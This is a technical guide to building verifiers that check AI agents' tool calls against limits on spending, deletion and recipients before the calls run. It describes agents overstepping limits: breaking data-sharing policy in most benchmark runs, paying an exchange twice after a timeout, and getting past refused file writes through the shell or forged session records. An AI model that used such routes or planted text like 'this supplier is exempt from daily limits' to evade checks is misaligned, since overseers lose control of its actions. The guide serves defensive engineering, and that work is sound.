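# Verifier rules for AI agent actions: writing, testing and maintaining limits on spending, deletion and recipients

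## What a verifier does and where it sits

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems by calling tools, which are functions that do things like pay an invoice, delete a database row or send an email. At each step the model picks a tool and fills in its arguments, the tool runs, and the result is added to the text the model uses to pick its next step. A verifier is a program that sits between the model and the tools. Before a tool runs, the verifier works out what the call would change and checks that against written rules. It then lets the call through, refuses it, or holds it for a person to review.

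Tools often don't check requests against policy, and a verifier is worth adding where they don't. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline help desk whose booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. With a cheap model as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. In a retail version, where the tools already refused forbidden requests, adding checks in front of them made little difference.

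Checking actions after they run, instead of before, can miss damage. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that a test still passes if it doesn't cover the damaged part, and that no person can audit every action of a fast agent. Money is also hard to recover once the agent has sent it.

The running example is an operations agent at a company. It pays suppliers, tidies databases and sends out documents, and the company has set it three limits:

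1. The agent may pay at most $2,000 on any one invoice and at most $5,000 in any one day.
2. The agent may not delete production records beyond recovery.
3. The agent may send documents only to recipients on the company's list.

### One payment, from proposal to commit

Suppose the agent has already paid out $2,900 today and now proposes to pay a supplier's $1,840 invoice. It has not yet made the payment. The proposal is an *action*, meaning one tool call with its arguments, which here are the invoice number, the amount and the supplier's account.

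The verifier reads the *state*, the records that an action can read or change. For this payment, they are the bank balance, the status of the invoice and the ledger of today's payments. The verifier uses the state and the action to predict what the records will look like afterwards. The balance will be $1,840 lower, the invoice will have gone from open to paid, and the day's total will be $4,740. The difference between the current and predicted records is the *state delta*.

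The verifier then checks the *invariants*, the conditions that must hold in every state the agent's actions lead to. An invariant becomes a *verifier rule* once someone writes it so that a program can determine whether it holds from the delta, the history of earlier actions and the *policy facts*, which are stored data such as the list of active suppliers. The payment is under $2,000 and the new total is under $5,000, so both parts of the spending limit hold. The verifier allows the action and the payment tool runs. The *commit* is the moment the money leaves.

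An hour later the agent proposes to pay another invoice, for $400. The amount is small, but it would bring the day's total to $5,140. The verifier blocks the payment, discards the predicted state without changing the real records, and sends the agent the reason.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) formalize this cycle in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. A transition function Δ takes the current state s and a tool call t to a predicted state s′ = Δ(s, t). A policy predicate Π labels each state Allow or Block. If Π(s′) is Block, the state remains s. Otherwise the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. For Π to enforce a daily cap, s has to include the day's total.

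The same scheme works for documents. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built a verifier called Sentinel that stores a company's contacts, documents and projects as a graph. To check an email that shares a document, Sentinel adds a link from the document to the recipient in a copy of the graph, then tests seven invariants on that copy. An invariant fails if, for example, an internal document is now connected to someone outside the company.

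### Prompt, judging model, coded rule

If the company had only written "never pay out more than $5,000 a day" into the agent's instructions, the limit would have reached the model in the same stream of text as the user's request, the contents of files and the output of tools. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that the model cannot tell these sources apart. An invoice with the line "this supplier is exempt from daily limits" would be part of the same stream as the limit.

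In 1972, Anderson set out three criteria for a reference monitor, the part of an operating system that checks every access. Nothing may bypass it or tamper with it, and people must be able to verify it. Li and colleagues apply these criteria to prompt rules, which meet none of them.

Putting the rule in the prompt makes breaches rarer, and the agent can pick a permitted action straight away instead of running into a refusal. But an agent can still break a rule in its prompt. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found this in every setting it tested.

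A second option is to have another model judge each action. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a judge that reviews every call that would change the state. The judge receives the pending action, the policy text and the conversation so far, then lists which requirements are met and which are not, and gives a verdict of pass or block. A judge can handle questions that can't be reduced to a formula, such as whether a user's request to "clean up old branches" covers deleting branches on a shared server.

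Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a judge of this kind, called auto mode. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad action. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their approval prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the judge blocked 89%.

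These are a vendor's figures for its own product, though the gap is wide. By the same figures, the judge let through about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic itself writes that the mode "does not eliminate risk". A judging model makes bad actions less frequent but cannot rule out any particular one.

Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current database and returns allow or reject. It doesn't call a model or write to the database. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and text in an invoice can't change how the gate adds $4,740 and $400. On airline tasks, *NOMOS* (2026) compared a coded gate with a judge modelled on PolicyGuard. The gate took about 3 microseconds per decision, while the judge needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations. Task success did not differ significantly between the two, so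 this evidence supports code more for its low compute use and predictability than for better results, at least when the judge is a strong model. With a weaker, locally run judge, the share of tasks that succeeded on all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with the gate.

A coded rule guarantees only what it states. The spending limit would let a $1,900 payment to a fraudster through because it checks only the amount. The guarantee also holds only for the facts the rule is given. Wu and Gong prove that Sentinel makes no errors if its records contain every relevant fact and its invariants capture the policy completely, including edge cases. Those conditions are hard to meet. In their own benchmark the records were complete by construction, yet Sentinel failed to block 37 of 304 violations, though it held ten of those for clarification. Some invariants had gaps, and some agents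 took actions that no invariant covered. In a separate experiment, Wu and Gong deleted half of the recorded entities at random, and detection fell from 100% to about 52% on average, even though the rules were unchanged.

A verifier can apply a rule exactly as written and still give the wrong answer, because the fact the rule depends on is sometimes a guess. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing on messages about a protected company, where a classifier estimates whether each message is about the company. The classifier gives one message a 0.45 chance of being about the company and another a 0.25 chance. With a cut-off of 0.5, both messages count as harmless, yet the probability that at least one of them is about the company could be as high as 0.70.

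### Four conditions for a working verifier

A correct rule protects nothing if the agent can get round the program that runs it. Four conditions have to hold:

- Every action passes through the verifier.
- The agent can change neither the rules nor the facts.
- The verifier refuses actions it does not recognise.
- If the verifier fails, the action does not run.

The idea of a verifier is partly an old one. A control from NIST, the American standards institute, requires a reference monitor that is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyse and test (reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*).

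**Every action must pass through the verifier.** Security engineers call this complete mediation, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that it requires the agent to have no other way to act. Many agents do have another way. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents and found that when the file tool refused a file write, the agent could still make it through the shell (the command line). *Kairos* (2026) points out that checks at the tool layer cover only the actions that an agent declares. A script that the agent writes and then runs is one declared action but may have dozens of effects.

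The most direct remedy is to withhold the credentials from the agent. In the design of *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), the target systems reject every credential except the broker's. For the operations agent, the bank would accept payment orders only under a credential that the verifier holds and the agent never has access to. Even then, it's worth counting the paths from the agent to the system. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdrew its initial claim to cover all of 123 paths after a proper enumeration found 59, of which 43 were covered.

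The agent should not be able to change the verifier's rules or the facts they depend on. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume an attacker who may know the policy but can neither edit it nor switch the monitor off. Builders are more likely to forget to protect the facts than the rules. If the operations agent may edit supplier records as part of its job, it can add an account to the supplier list and then pay it without breaking any rule about listed suppliers. Changes to the list therefore need their own rule or a person's approval. The record of past actions needs the same protection. The day's spending total should come from the bank's ledger and never from the agent's notes, because all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a forged record as a genuine user message when they resumed a session.

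**Unknown actions.** A verifier can't predict what a newly connected tool will change, so it can't test the tool's calls against the invariants. A list of permitted calls stops the new tool, whereas a list of forbidden calls would let it through. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway that uses the permitted-list approach. According to its release announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything except what the policy permits. It covers only the traffic that the customer routes through it, so the customer is still responsible for complete mediation.

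**If the verifier fails, the action does not run.** In the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues, when a gate crashed, the software logged the error and ran the call anyway, so that bugs in the gates would not add wrongful refusals. That is reasonable in a simulation. With real money, the same design would let a timeout in the ledger database switch off the daily cap, and anyone who could cause timeouts could switch it off at will. Stopping on failure means that a verifier outage halts all of the agent's payments, so the company needs a manual way to pay urgent bills.

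### How this differs from a permission check

An ordinary permission check determines who may call which tool. The operations agent needs permission to pay invoices to do its job, so the $400 payment would pass this check. The problem was the total that the payment led to.

Modern permission systems can check more than who is calling which tool. AWS lets customers write rules based on the user's identity and the tool's parameters. Such a rule can limit a single payment to $2,000 because the call includes the amount. A daily cap also depends on the day's earlier payments, which the call doesn't include, so the rule must get them from another source.

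Wu and Gong give an example where the effect is harder to spot. A user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. There is no attacker, the user is allowed to make the request, and the agent is allowed to share files. But one of the folder's three documents is a headcount plan that the personnel department put there and that only personnel and management may read. The breach can be found only by working out who would receive each document.

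Permissions still matter to the design, since they are what keeps the agent away from the bank except through the verifier.

### Three answers, two kinds of error

The verifier returns *allow*, *block* or *defer*. When it blocks an action, it should also return the reason to the agent. Otherwise, *Kairos* warns, the agent continues as if the action had taken effect, and the operations agent might tell a supplier that the money is on its way. Hong and colleagues read through their agents' runs and found that an agent given an explanation often retried with a permitted alternative and finished the task. *Defer* means that the action waits for a human reviewer. Sentinel defers when its records are too incomplete to decide whether an invariant holds, and for some rules it defers even when the breach is clear. Which breaches to defer depends on whether they are worth a reviewer's time.

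A verifier's errors are *false blocks*, where it refuses a legitimate action, and *missed violations*, where it allows an action that breaks the policy. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Anthropic published both rates for the judge in auto mode, which works in two stages. The fast first stage, which is told to err towards blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. The second stage, which reasons about whatever the first has flagged, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised missed violations to 17%. (That is about nine of only 52 harmful actions, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.) Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all approval prompts, and arguably a step back for those who check every action with care. A company where someone now checks every invoice before payment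 is in the second group.

Coded rules also make both errors, and their accuracy can vary widely within one system. Of the four gates that Reddy and colleagues ran together, one was right in all 161 of its refusals, while another was right in 5% of its refusals.

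## Predicting what an action will change

The verifier could predict the state delta for the $1,840 payment with simple arithmetic, but other actions are harder to predict. If the operations agent runs a clean-up script on a customer database, the call contains the script's name and perhaps a date, but not which rows the script will delete. The verifier can get a preview from the database, run the script in a way that it can undo, or apply the action to its own model of the records. All three methods miss some effects, and different tools may need different methods.

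*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools by their effect. A pure tool computes a result from its arguments, and a read tool reads the state without changing it. A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool makes a permanent one. Pure and read calls don't change the state, so the verifier can let them through quickly without predicting their effects, though it may need to record what the agent has read. A fixed label doesn't work for a general tool like the shell, which can do any of these things depending on the command.

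### Previews from the target system

Some systems can report what a request would do without doing it. Terraform, a tool that builds and changes cloud infrastructure from text files, has a plan command that lists the resources it would create, change or destroy. The list can reveal effects that are hard to spot in the request. For example, a small edit to a database's settings sometimes forces Terraform to destroy the database and build a new one, and the plan lists this as a replacement. The verifier should request the preview itself, because an agent could pass on an altered copy.

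A preview means the builder doesn't have to reproduce the target system's logic, but it covers only what the vendor chose to include. For example, Terraform doesn't run the scripts attached to a resource while planning, so the plan can't list what those scripts would change. The plan also marks some values as unknown until after the change.

A "dry run" may not predict changes at all. For AWS's virtual servers, the dry-run option only checks whether the caller has permission. Before relying on a preview, a builder should run the same actions on a test system and compare the actual changes with those the preview listed.

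### Running the action and undoing it

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards as a whole. The verifier can open a transaction, run the deletion, count the missing rows, and roll everything back if the count breaks a rule. This lets it measure what the deletion changes instead of predicting it. The measurement includes the effects of triggers, which are pieces of code that the database runs automatically when a row changes, and cascading deletions, such as the removal of a customer's orders along with the customer.

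But rollback can undo only changes inside the database. If a trigger calls an outside service, the call has already gone out by the time the verifier reads the delta. If a trigger adds a message to a queue, the delta contains a new row in the queue but not the email that another program will send after the commit. An open transaction also locks the rows it has changed, so the verifier can't keep it open for hours while a reviewer decides.

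*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to files, commands and messages. When the agent issues a command, the system copies the working directory and runs the command in the copy, with network access off by default. It then lists the files the command created, changed or deleted. Later reads go to the copy, so the agent can build on its own changes before they reach the real files.

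A list of changed files can reveal the effects of programs started by a tool, which the verifier can't determine from the tool call. It exposed problems in two test cases. In one, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file in the SSH configuration, which controls remote logins. In the other, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted directory but deleted more files than the policy allowed.

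A copy doesn't help with messages, because nobody can recall them once they are sent. Cordon therefore holds outgoing messages and service calls in an *outbox* until the whole task has passed its checks. The agent gets no reply before then, so if the operations agent needed the bank's confirmation number for its next step, it would have to stop and wait.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Adapters that imitated existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the adapters, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how Cordon would perform elsewhere. The rollback results are easier to interpret. Cordon undid failed steps in about 4 milliseconds and left no differences, whereas restoring the files with Git, the usual version-control tool,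 left a median of 73 because Git ignores files it doesn't track.

Cordon also has gaps. It can't undo the effects of plugins it doesn't support or of tools whose effects it can't observe, so it either blocks those calls or records that it can't reverse them. Commands that need the network go through a proxy that allows only listed hosts, but nothing can retrieve the data they send. To save time, the snapshots leave out some large directories, including the one where Git keeps a project's history, so the delta would presumably not show that a command had destroyed that history.

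*Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction for agents that allows for effects like these. The transaction commits only if it preserves every invariant; otherwise the system rolls its effects back or compensates for them. Compensating means taking a new action to offset the old one, such as asking a supplier for a refund, which the supplier may refuse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, notes that payments and messages often have no literal undo, and found that only 27 of the works offered any rollback. The verifier therefore has to predict the delta of each of the operations agent's payments before any money moves.

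### Applying the action to a model of the state

The payment check in the running example already worked this way. The action isn't run, so there is nothing to undo, and the method works for payments and emails as well as database rows.

However, the model contains only the effects its author wrote down. If the bank charges $15 for transfers abroad and the author forgot the fee, every predicted balance after such a transfer is $15 too high. A trigger that someone added last week is missing from the model too. For a script, the author would have to work out in advance everything it might do, so running it in a copy is usually better.

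Documentation can mislead even a careful author. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes an exchange that documented its "cancel and replace" request as all-or-nothing. In fact, the exchange cancelled the old order before rejecting the replacement, which left the user with no order. A model built from the documentation would have ruled out that outcome.

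### Sentinel, step by step

Sentinel's graph of a company's records is a model of this kind. Wu and Gong give the example of an agent that reads a brief written for partners, then an internal financial report, and then emails a summary of both to Tom, who works for an outside partner. Sentinel allows the two reads and notes the documents in a list for the session. When the agent proposes the email, Sentinel goes through five steps:

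1. **Translate.** Sentinel turns the call into a set of proposed changes, M. It looks up Tom and adds a "data flows to" link from each document on the session's list. Here M contains two links, one from the brief to Tom and one from the report to Tom. For a request to delete an email thread, M would contain the removal of that thread.
2. **Copy.** Sentinel creates an overlay, an empty list of differences that sits on top of the real graph.
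3. **Apply.** It writes the two links into the overlay and leaves the real graph alone.
4. **Check.** It tests seven invariants on the graph as it looks through the overlay. The brief passes because its label permits partners. The report fails because it is internal and Tom is external.
5. **Decide.** The most severe result wins, so Sentinel blocks the email and returns an explanation that names the report and Tom.

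Sentinel can't determine which documents influenced the summary, so its translation step deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the email contains information from everything the agent has read in the session. Applied literally, this assumption would also block the agent from emailing Tom about lunch after it had opened the report.

**Three values.** An invariant in Sentinel is a function of the changed graph G′, the proposed changes M and the session S:

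I(G′, M, S) ∈ {holds, violated, cannot be determined}

An action is safe only if all seven invariants hold. Four are hard, so violating one blocks the action. The other three are soft, and violating one leads to a deferral, which Wu and Gong call "Clarify". For example, deleting an important email thread requires the user's confirmation. Sentinel also defers when it can't determine whether an invariant holds.

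The check needs a third value because some facts may be missing from the records. If a rule requires the recipient to be an active contact and the address isn't in the company's records, a check with only two values would have to treat the recipient as active or inactive. However, Wu and Gong still list deferring when records are absent, instead of allowing by default, among the open questions in their conclusion. A builder who copies the design should test that case separately.

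Invariants only read the graph, so adding one can't undo a block by another. A company can therefore add invariants without weakening the set, though each new one may cause more false blocks.

The overlay starts empty and stores only what the action adds or removes, because copying a whole company's graph for every email would be slow. Every other lookup goes to the original graph and takes constant time. Each invariant check goes through only the proposed changes or the recipients, so the total work is O(|M|), meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of changes. Sharing ten documents with one person takes the same amount of work in a firm of fifty people as in one of fifty thousand.

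Wu and Gong measured under a millisecond per check on a graph of about 100 nodes and rely on the proof for larger graphs. The proof covers only rules that can be checked from the changes and their immediate surroundings. Checking that no outsider can reach a document through any chain of group memberships would mean following those chains, which would take longer as they grew. M also grows over a long session, since every document the agent reads adds a link to each later email. Even so, this is much faster than Cordon's approach, where the time to start a command grows with the size of the directory it copies.

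### The PhantomPolicy test

Wu and Gong tested Sentinel on PhantomPolicy, a benchmark they wrote for violations that an agent can't detect from its own context. It has 60 cases in which the obvious action breaks a policy and 60 safe cases. The tools return ordinary business data without policy labels. No file has "confidential" in its name, and three contacts are called John Chen, one of them an outside lawyer who is no longer active.

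Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each ran all 120 cases. People then reviewed the 600 traces (records of everything the agent did) and labelled each one according to what had happened. This review changed 32 of the original labels.

The agents broke the policy in 286 of the 300 runs on risky cases, or 95.3%. Their instructions told them to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, and Wu and Gong accept that this probably raised the rate. In a second set of 600 runs, the instructions also contained the company's general rules, and violations on risky cases fell to 122 of 300, or 40.7%. The effect varied by model, with violation rates ranging from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

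The rules came without the facts needed to apply them, such as which file was restricted. So the models that did better must have relied on caution or on hints in the request. The reviewers didn't count how often a model turned down a safe request, so some of the improvement may have come from caution that also blocked legitimate work.

Sentinel judged 599 traces from the first set and got 93% of them right, with 5 false blocks and 37 missed violations. A simple filter that searched the visible text for sums of money and sensitive keywords was right 69% of the time and caught only 40% of the violations. Sentinel blocked 58 of GPT-5.4 nano's 62 violations but only 46 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 62, so its detection rate with one agent may not hold for another.

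These results come from favourable conditions. Wu and Gong gave Sentinel complete records and scored it on completed traces. They also replayed 2,975 tool calls to compare checking before each call with checking afterwards, and the decisions were identical, as expected from a deterministic check. But no agent in the test received a block, so the results don't show what the agents would have tried next. The records also stayed the same while Sentinel checked them, whereas a live company's records may change.

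### When the state changes between check and commit

Suppose the verifier finds that an invoice is open and approves the payment. A second later, before the money leaves, a clerk pays the same invoice by hand. By the time the agent's payment runs, the verifier's approval is out of date. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the problem on a real database with sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. When they forced a change between the check and the write, an ordinary check followed by a separate write produced unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check.

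In another test, changes arrived at random times. With sixteen other programs writing and most of the changes harmful, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe when the agent acted on data it had read 0.3 seconds earlier. A fresh check immediately before the write kept the rate at 0.2% or less in every configuration. In ordinary traffic, a late check removes most of the danger, but the danger grows with the time between the check and the write. If a reviewer takes two hours to approve a deferred payment, the verifier has to run its checks again after the approval.

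To close the gap completely, the check has to be part of the write. One way is to bind the decision to a version number that rises whenever the record changes. The database then makes the write only if the number is the same as at the time of the check. Terraform has a similar safeguard and refuses to apply a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since. Another way is to repeat the conditions inside the write: mark this invoice as paid *if* it is still open and still approved. Zheng and colleagues compared both, along with a stricter guard that reacts to any change anywhere in the system. None of the three let an unsafe write through when the danger was one that the declared conditions covered, but they differed in other ways:

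| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that caused a block | Dangers outside the declared conditions that it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| the record has not changed | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| the declared conditions still hold | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The 80% depends on how many of the harmless changes touched the record, which the researchers chose. The last column is a more useful warning, because it shows that repeating the conditions protects only against changes the rule's author thought of. An approval that expired after the check got through because no condition covered expiry. A version number catches changes that nobody anticipated, as long as they touch the record. For payments, it is sensible to bind to the version and, on a mismatch, run all the rules again on the new state before refusing anything.

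The verifier has to take the version number from its own log of what it read. When Zheng and colleagues instead used the number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. One small model wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 44% of its proposals. Sometimes the record had since been updated to exactly that number, so the check passed even though the model had read an older version.

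**Conditions on other records.** A version number on the invoice doesn't stop payments from exceeding the daily cap. Suppose the day's total is $2,900 and two copies of the agent propose payments of $1,840 and $1,200 at the same moment. One check calculates a new total of $4,740 and the other $4,100, so both pass. Together the payments bring the total to $5,940, which is over the cap, although neither invoice has changed.

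Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case, in which one program deletes a file while another adds a reference to it. Putting the extra condition into the delete statement caught references that were already in the database, but failed in all 100 trials where the two operations overlapped. Unsafe deletions fell to zero only when both programs had to take the same lock before checking, which raised the typical time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. For the cap, every payment would have to take a lock on the day's total before the verifier checks it.

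Permissions stored in another system have the same weakness. When Zheng and colleagues revoked a permission just after the outside check, the write still went ahead. They suggest that the system making the write should validate a token that ties the decision to that write.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) addresses the problem at the level of tools. A model labels pairs of tools that are risky to use in sequence, and the system either halts when such a pair comes up or replaces it with one combined tool, so that the agent has no time to think between checking and acting. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these measures and a rewritten prompt together reduced the share of flawed runs from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks. That gain is modest, and conditional writes look like the better option where the database supports them.

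After a block, the agent needs to know the current state as well as the reason. Zheng and colleagues gave small models different notices in cases where no retry was safe. Models told only that the version had changed, and given a possibly outdated copy of the record, retried 48% of the time. Giving them the current state reduced this to 27%, and adding the failed condition and its present value reduced it to 1.6%.

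### The order of checks for an irreversible payment

Yin's paper, from August 2026, describes a wallet service that lets an agent move money on public ledgers such as Ethereum, where nobody can reverse a completed transfer. The tool that sends money works through its checks in this order:

1. It resolves the request to one exact transfer, with the source, the destination, the asset and the amount. If several transfers would fit the request, it asks the user which one to make.
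2. It checks that the caller is allowed to make this kind of transfer.
3. It reads the current balance from the ledger, bypassing any cache, and refuses if the balance is too low.
4. If the call isn't marked as confirmed, it returns a preview of the transfer and stops.
5. Only now does it derive the signing key, sign the transfer and send it.
6. It looks for the transfer on the ledger for up to 12 seconds. If it finds the transfer, it reports "sent", and otherwise it reports "uncertain".

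The balance check comes before the preview so that the user never confirms a transfer that can't go through. After the user confirms, the agent calls the tool again and the list starts from the top, so the tool reads the balance a second time shortly before signing. If the balance has dropped, the tool refuses rather than sending a smaller amount that the user never saw. For the operations agent, the spending rules would go between steps 3 and 4 so that they also run before and after the confirmation.

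Yin proves that, with these checks and safeguards against duplicates, a request has either no effect or exactly the previewed effect, once. The proof doesn't cover whether the preview matches what the user meant, and it assumes that the code is correct. For a time, a bug in the code let unconfirmed transfers get past step 4, because some clients sent the confirmation flag as the text "false", which the programming language treated as true.

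The experimental evidence is weaker than the reasoning. On 60 difficult prompts, the full set of checks raised the share of acceptable outcomes from 10% to 82% with Claude, but only from 57% to 60% with a Gemini model that tended to refuse risky transfers even without the checks. Yin is the sole author, works for the company that makes the wallet, and hasn't released the transaction data.

### Unknown outcomes and duplicate requests

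The "uncertain" answer in step 6 is meant to prevent an agent from repeating an action that has already succeeded. On 30 April 2026, an agent using Yin's wallet tried to make its daily exchange of 200 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar, for bitcoin. The tool returned an error, so the agent tried again. Both exchanges had in fact gone through, three minutes apart, and the agent had spent 400 USDT.

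A timeout means only that no answer arrived. The payment may have failed, or it may have succeeded and the reply got lost. Under Yin's rule, the agent may repeat an irreversible action only after confirming in the ledger that the first attempt had no effect. This is less convenient, since in 28 of 87 scheduled runs the agent handed the matter to a person instead of repeating a transfer. Cordon also doesn't resend a message after a crash unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

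Some calls are harmless to repeat. Setting a delivery address twice leaves the same address, but paying twice moves the money twice. *Small agents should know what their tools do* gives each tool a second label for whether repeating a call has a further effect, and the verifier can use that label to decide which calls to protect against repetition.

The standard protection is to give each thing the user wants done a single key and include that key in every attempt to do it. The system stores its response under the key and, if the key arrives again, returns the stored response without acting. Yin's service does this for incoming requests, using a key computed from the sender and the exact bytes of the request. In one incident, a proxy reported an error although the request had succeeded, and the sender repeated the request eight seconds later. Yin shipped a fix that day that returns the original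 response in such cases.

The service keeps keys for only 30 seconds, so it counts a later repeat as new. A request with the same meaning but different formatting also gets a new key. If two identical requests arrive within 30 seconds, the service counts them as one, even if the user wanted both.

For the operations agent, the invoice number makes a better key because it stays the same however the agent words the request and however long it waits. The verifier should set the key itself. If the model set it, it might generate a new key for each attempt, and the verifier would not recognize the repeats. The models that wrote the wrong version number made a similar mistake.

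The verifier also has to check, as part of the write, that the invoice is still open. The key alone would miss an invoice that a clerk paid by hand, because that payment leaves no key. Zheng and colleagues found that a guard that looked for a marker of earlier attempts missed changes that someone else had made without the marker.

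## Rules that cap spending

The simplest spending rule allows any payment of up to $2,000. On its own, this rule would let the operations agent pay fifty invoices of $1,900 in an afternoon, for a total of $95,000.

A rule that limits each payment to $2,000 doesn't fully enforce that limit per invoice. If the agent pays a $3,600 invoice in two instalments of $1,800, both pass, so the rule has to add up everything paid on the same invoice number. It should also refuse zero and negative amounts, because a payment of −$500 is within the limit and would lower the day's total.

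A daily cap adds the new payment to the day's earlier ones, so an agent can't get around it by making many small payments. It still fails when payments overlap, when the final charge is higher than expected, and when nobody knows whether a payment went through.

### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, June 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning a budget. The agents spent the money on calls to language models rather than on invoices, but many of the faults would also affect payments.

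Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 63 described overruns. In most of the rest, maintainers acknowledged that their software had no working cap or users asked for one.

Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause. The largest group, with 27 reports, was retry loops, where an agent repeats a failing call and pays each time. In 22 reports the software didn't show costs properly, in 13 the prompts kept growing, and in 12 the software had no overall budget feature. Another 11 involved work handed to several agents at once. These counts are rough, because a second person who sorted the reports agreed with Khan only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

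One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Khan selected projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. In a separate sample of 20 projects chosen by popularity, 12 had similar reports, though only one person classified them. Khan found no case in which a cap had stopped an overrun before anyone paid, but this is weak evidence against caps because people rarely file bug reports about caps that worked.

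### Reserve, settle, release

The lock on the day's total, described in the previous section, keeps simultaneous payments from together exceeding the cap. But if the verifier held the lock until the bank replied, every other payment would have to wait, possibly for hours.

The solution is to set the money aside first. The verifier *reserves* the amount before it sends the payment, and needs the lock only for that moment. When the bank reports the final charge, the verifier *settles* the payment: it records the charge as spent and returns any difference. If the payment definitely didn't happen, the verifier *releases* the whole reservation. The full rule is:

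settled spending + reserved amounts + largest possible charge of the new payment ≤ cap for the period

Suppose the operations agent has $3,100 in settled payments today and a $900 payment on its way to the bank. It now proposes to pay an €850 invoice, which will cost about $930 and at most $950. The total would be $3,100 + $900 + $950 = $4,950, so the payment passes. At the same moment, a second copy of the agent proposes a $400 payment, which the verifier blocks because it would bring the total to $5,350.

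If the verifier had looked only at settled spending, it would have calculated $4,050 for the first payment and $3,500 for the second. It would have allowed both, and the day could have ended at $5,350. With the full rule, the ledger might develop like this:

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $3,100 | $900 | $4,000 |
| The verifier reserves $950 for the euro invoice | $3,100 | $1,850 | $4,950 |
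| The verifier blocks the $400 payment | $3,100 | $1,850 | $4,950 |
| The euro invoice settles at $930 | $4,030 | $900 | $4,930 |
| The bank confirms that it rejected the $900 payment | $4,030 | $0 | $4,030 |
| The agent proposes the $400 payment again and it passes | $4,030 | $400 | $4,430 |

If the $400 request had arrived first, it would have passed and the euro invoice would have failed. The rule keeps the total under the cap but doesn't rank payments by urgency.

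The verifier has to check the total and write the reservation in one indivisible operation. If it did these separately for the $950 request, it could check the $400 request in between, against a total still at $4,000, and approve that request too. In a database, a single conditional update can do both by adding $950 to the reserved amount only if the sum stays within $5,000.

Khan tested this with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent made one model call, which the software estimated at 31 units but which cost 23. Without a lock, all three checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, so they spent 69 units and broke the cap in all 30 trials. With a lock around the check and the reservation, they never broke it in 30 trials. The setup was nearly deterministic, so the 30 trials amount to one demonstration repeated, but they show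 how the fault arises.

The locked version let only one agent through, because two reservations of 31 units come to 62, which is over the budget. The two calls would have cost only 46 units together and fitted within it, so a reservation system refuses some payments that would have been affordable.

**Payments waiting for approval.** An amount should also stay reserved while a person decides on a deferred payment. Otherwise the agent could spend the same money elsewhere, and the approved payment would break the cap. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that does this for computing resources, requiring that consumed plus reserved amounts never exceed the budget. After an approval, the system reruns its checks but doesn't reserve the amount again.

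If the reviewer refuses or doesn't answer in time, Zhang's system releases 80% of the reservation and charges the agent the rest, to discourage agents from tying up resources with pointless requests. This charge would make no sense for a cap on money, because the invoice was never paid. Limiting the number of pending requests would serve the same purpose.

### The largest possible charge

The verifier has to reserve the largest possible charge because an estimate can be too low. If it reserves $950 and the payee can draw $1,100, spending can exceed the cap. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (October 2026), Zhu and Wang guarantee a hard limit only if the verifier reserves the maximum charge, a trusted part of the system calculates that maximum before the action runs, and the gateway that carries out the action blocks any higher charge.

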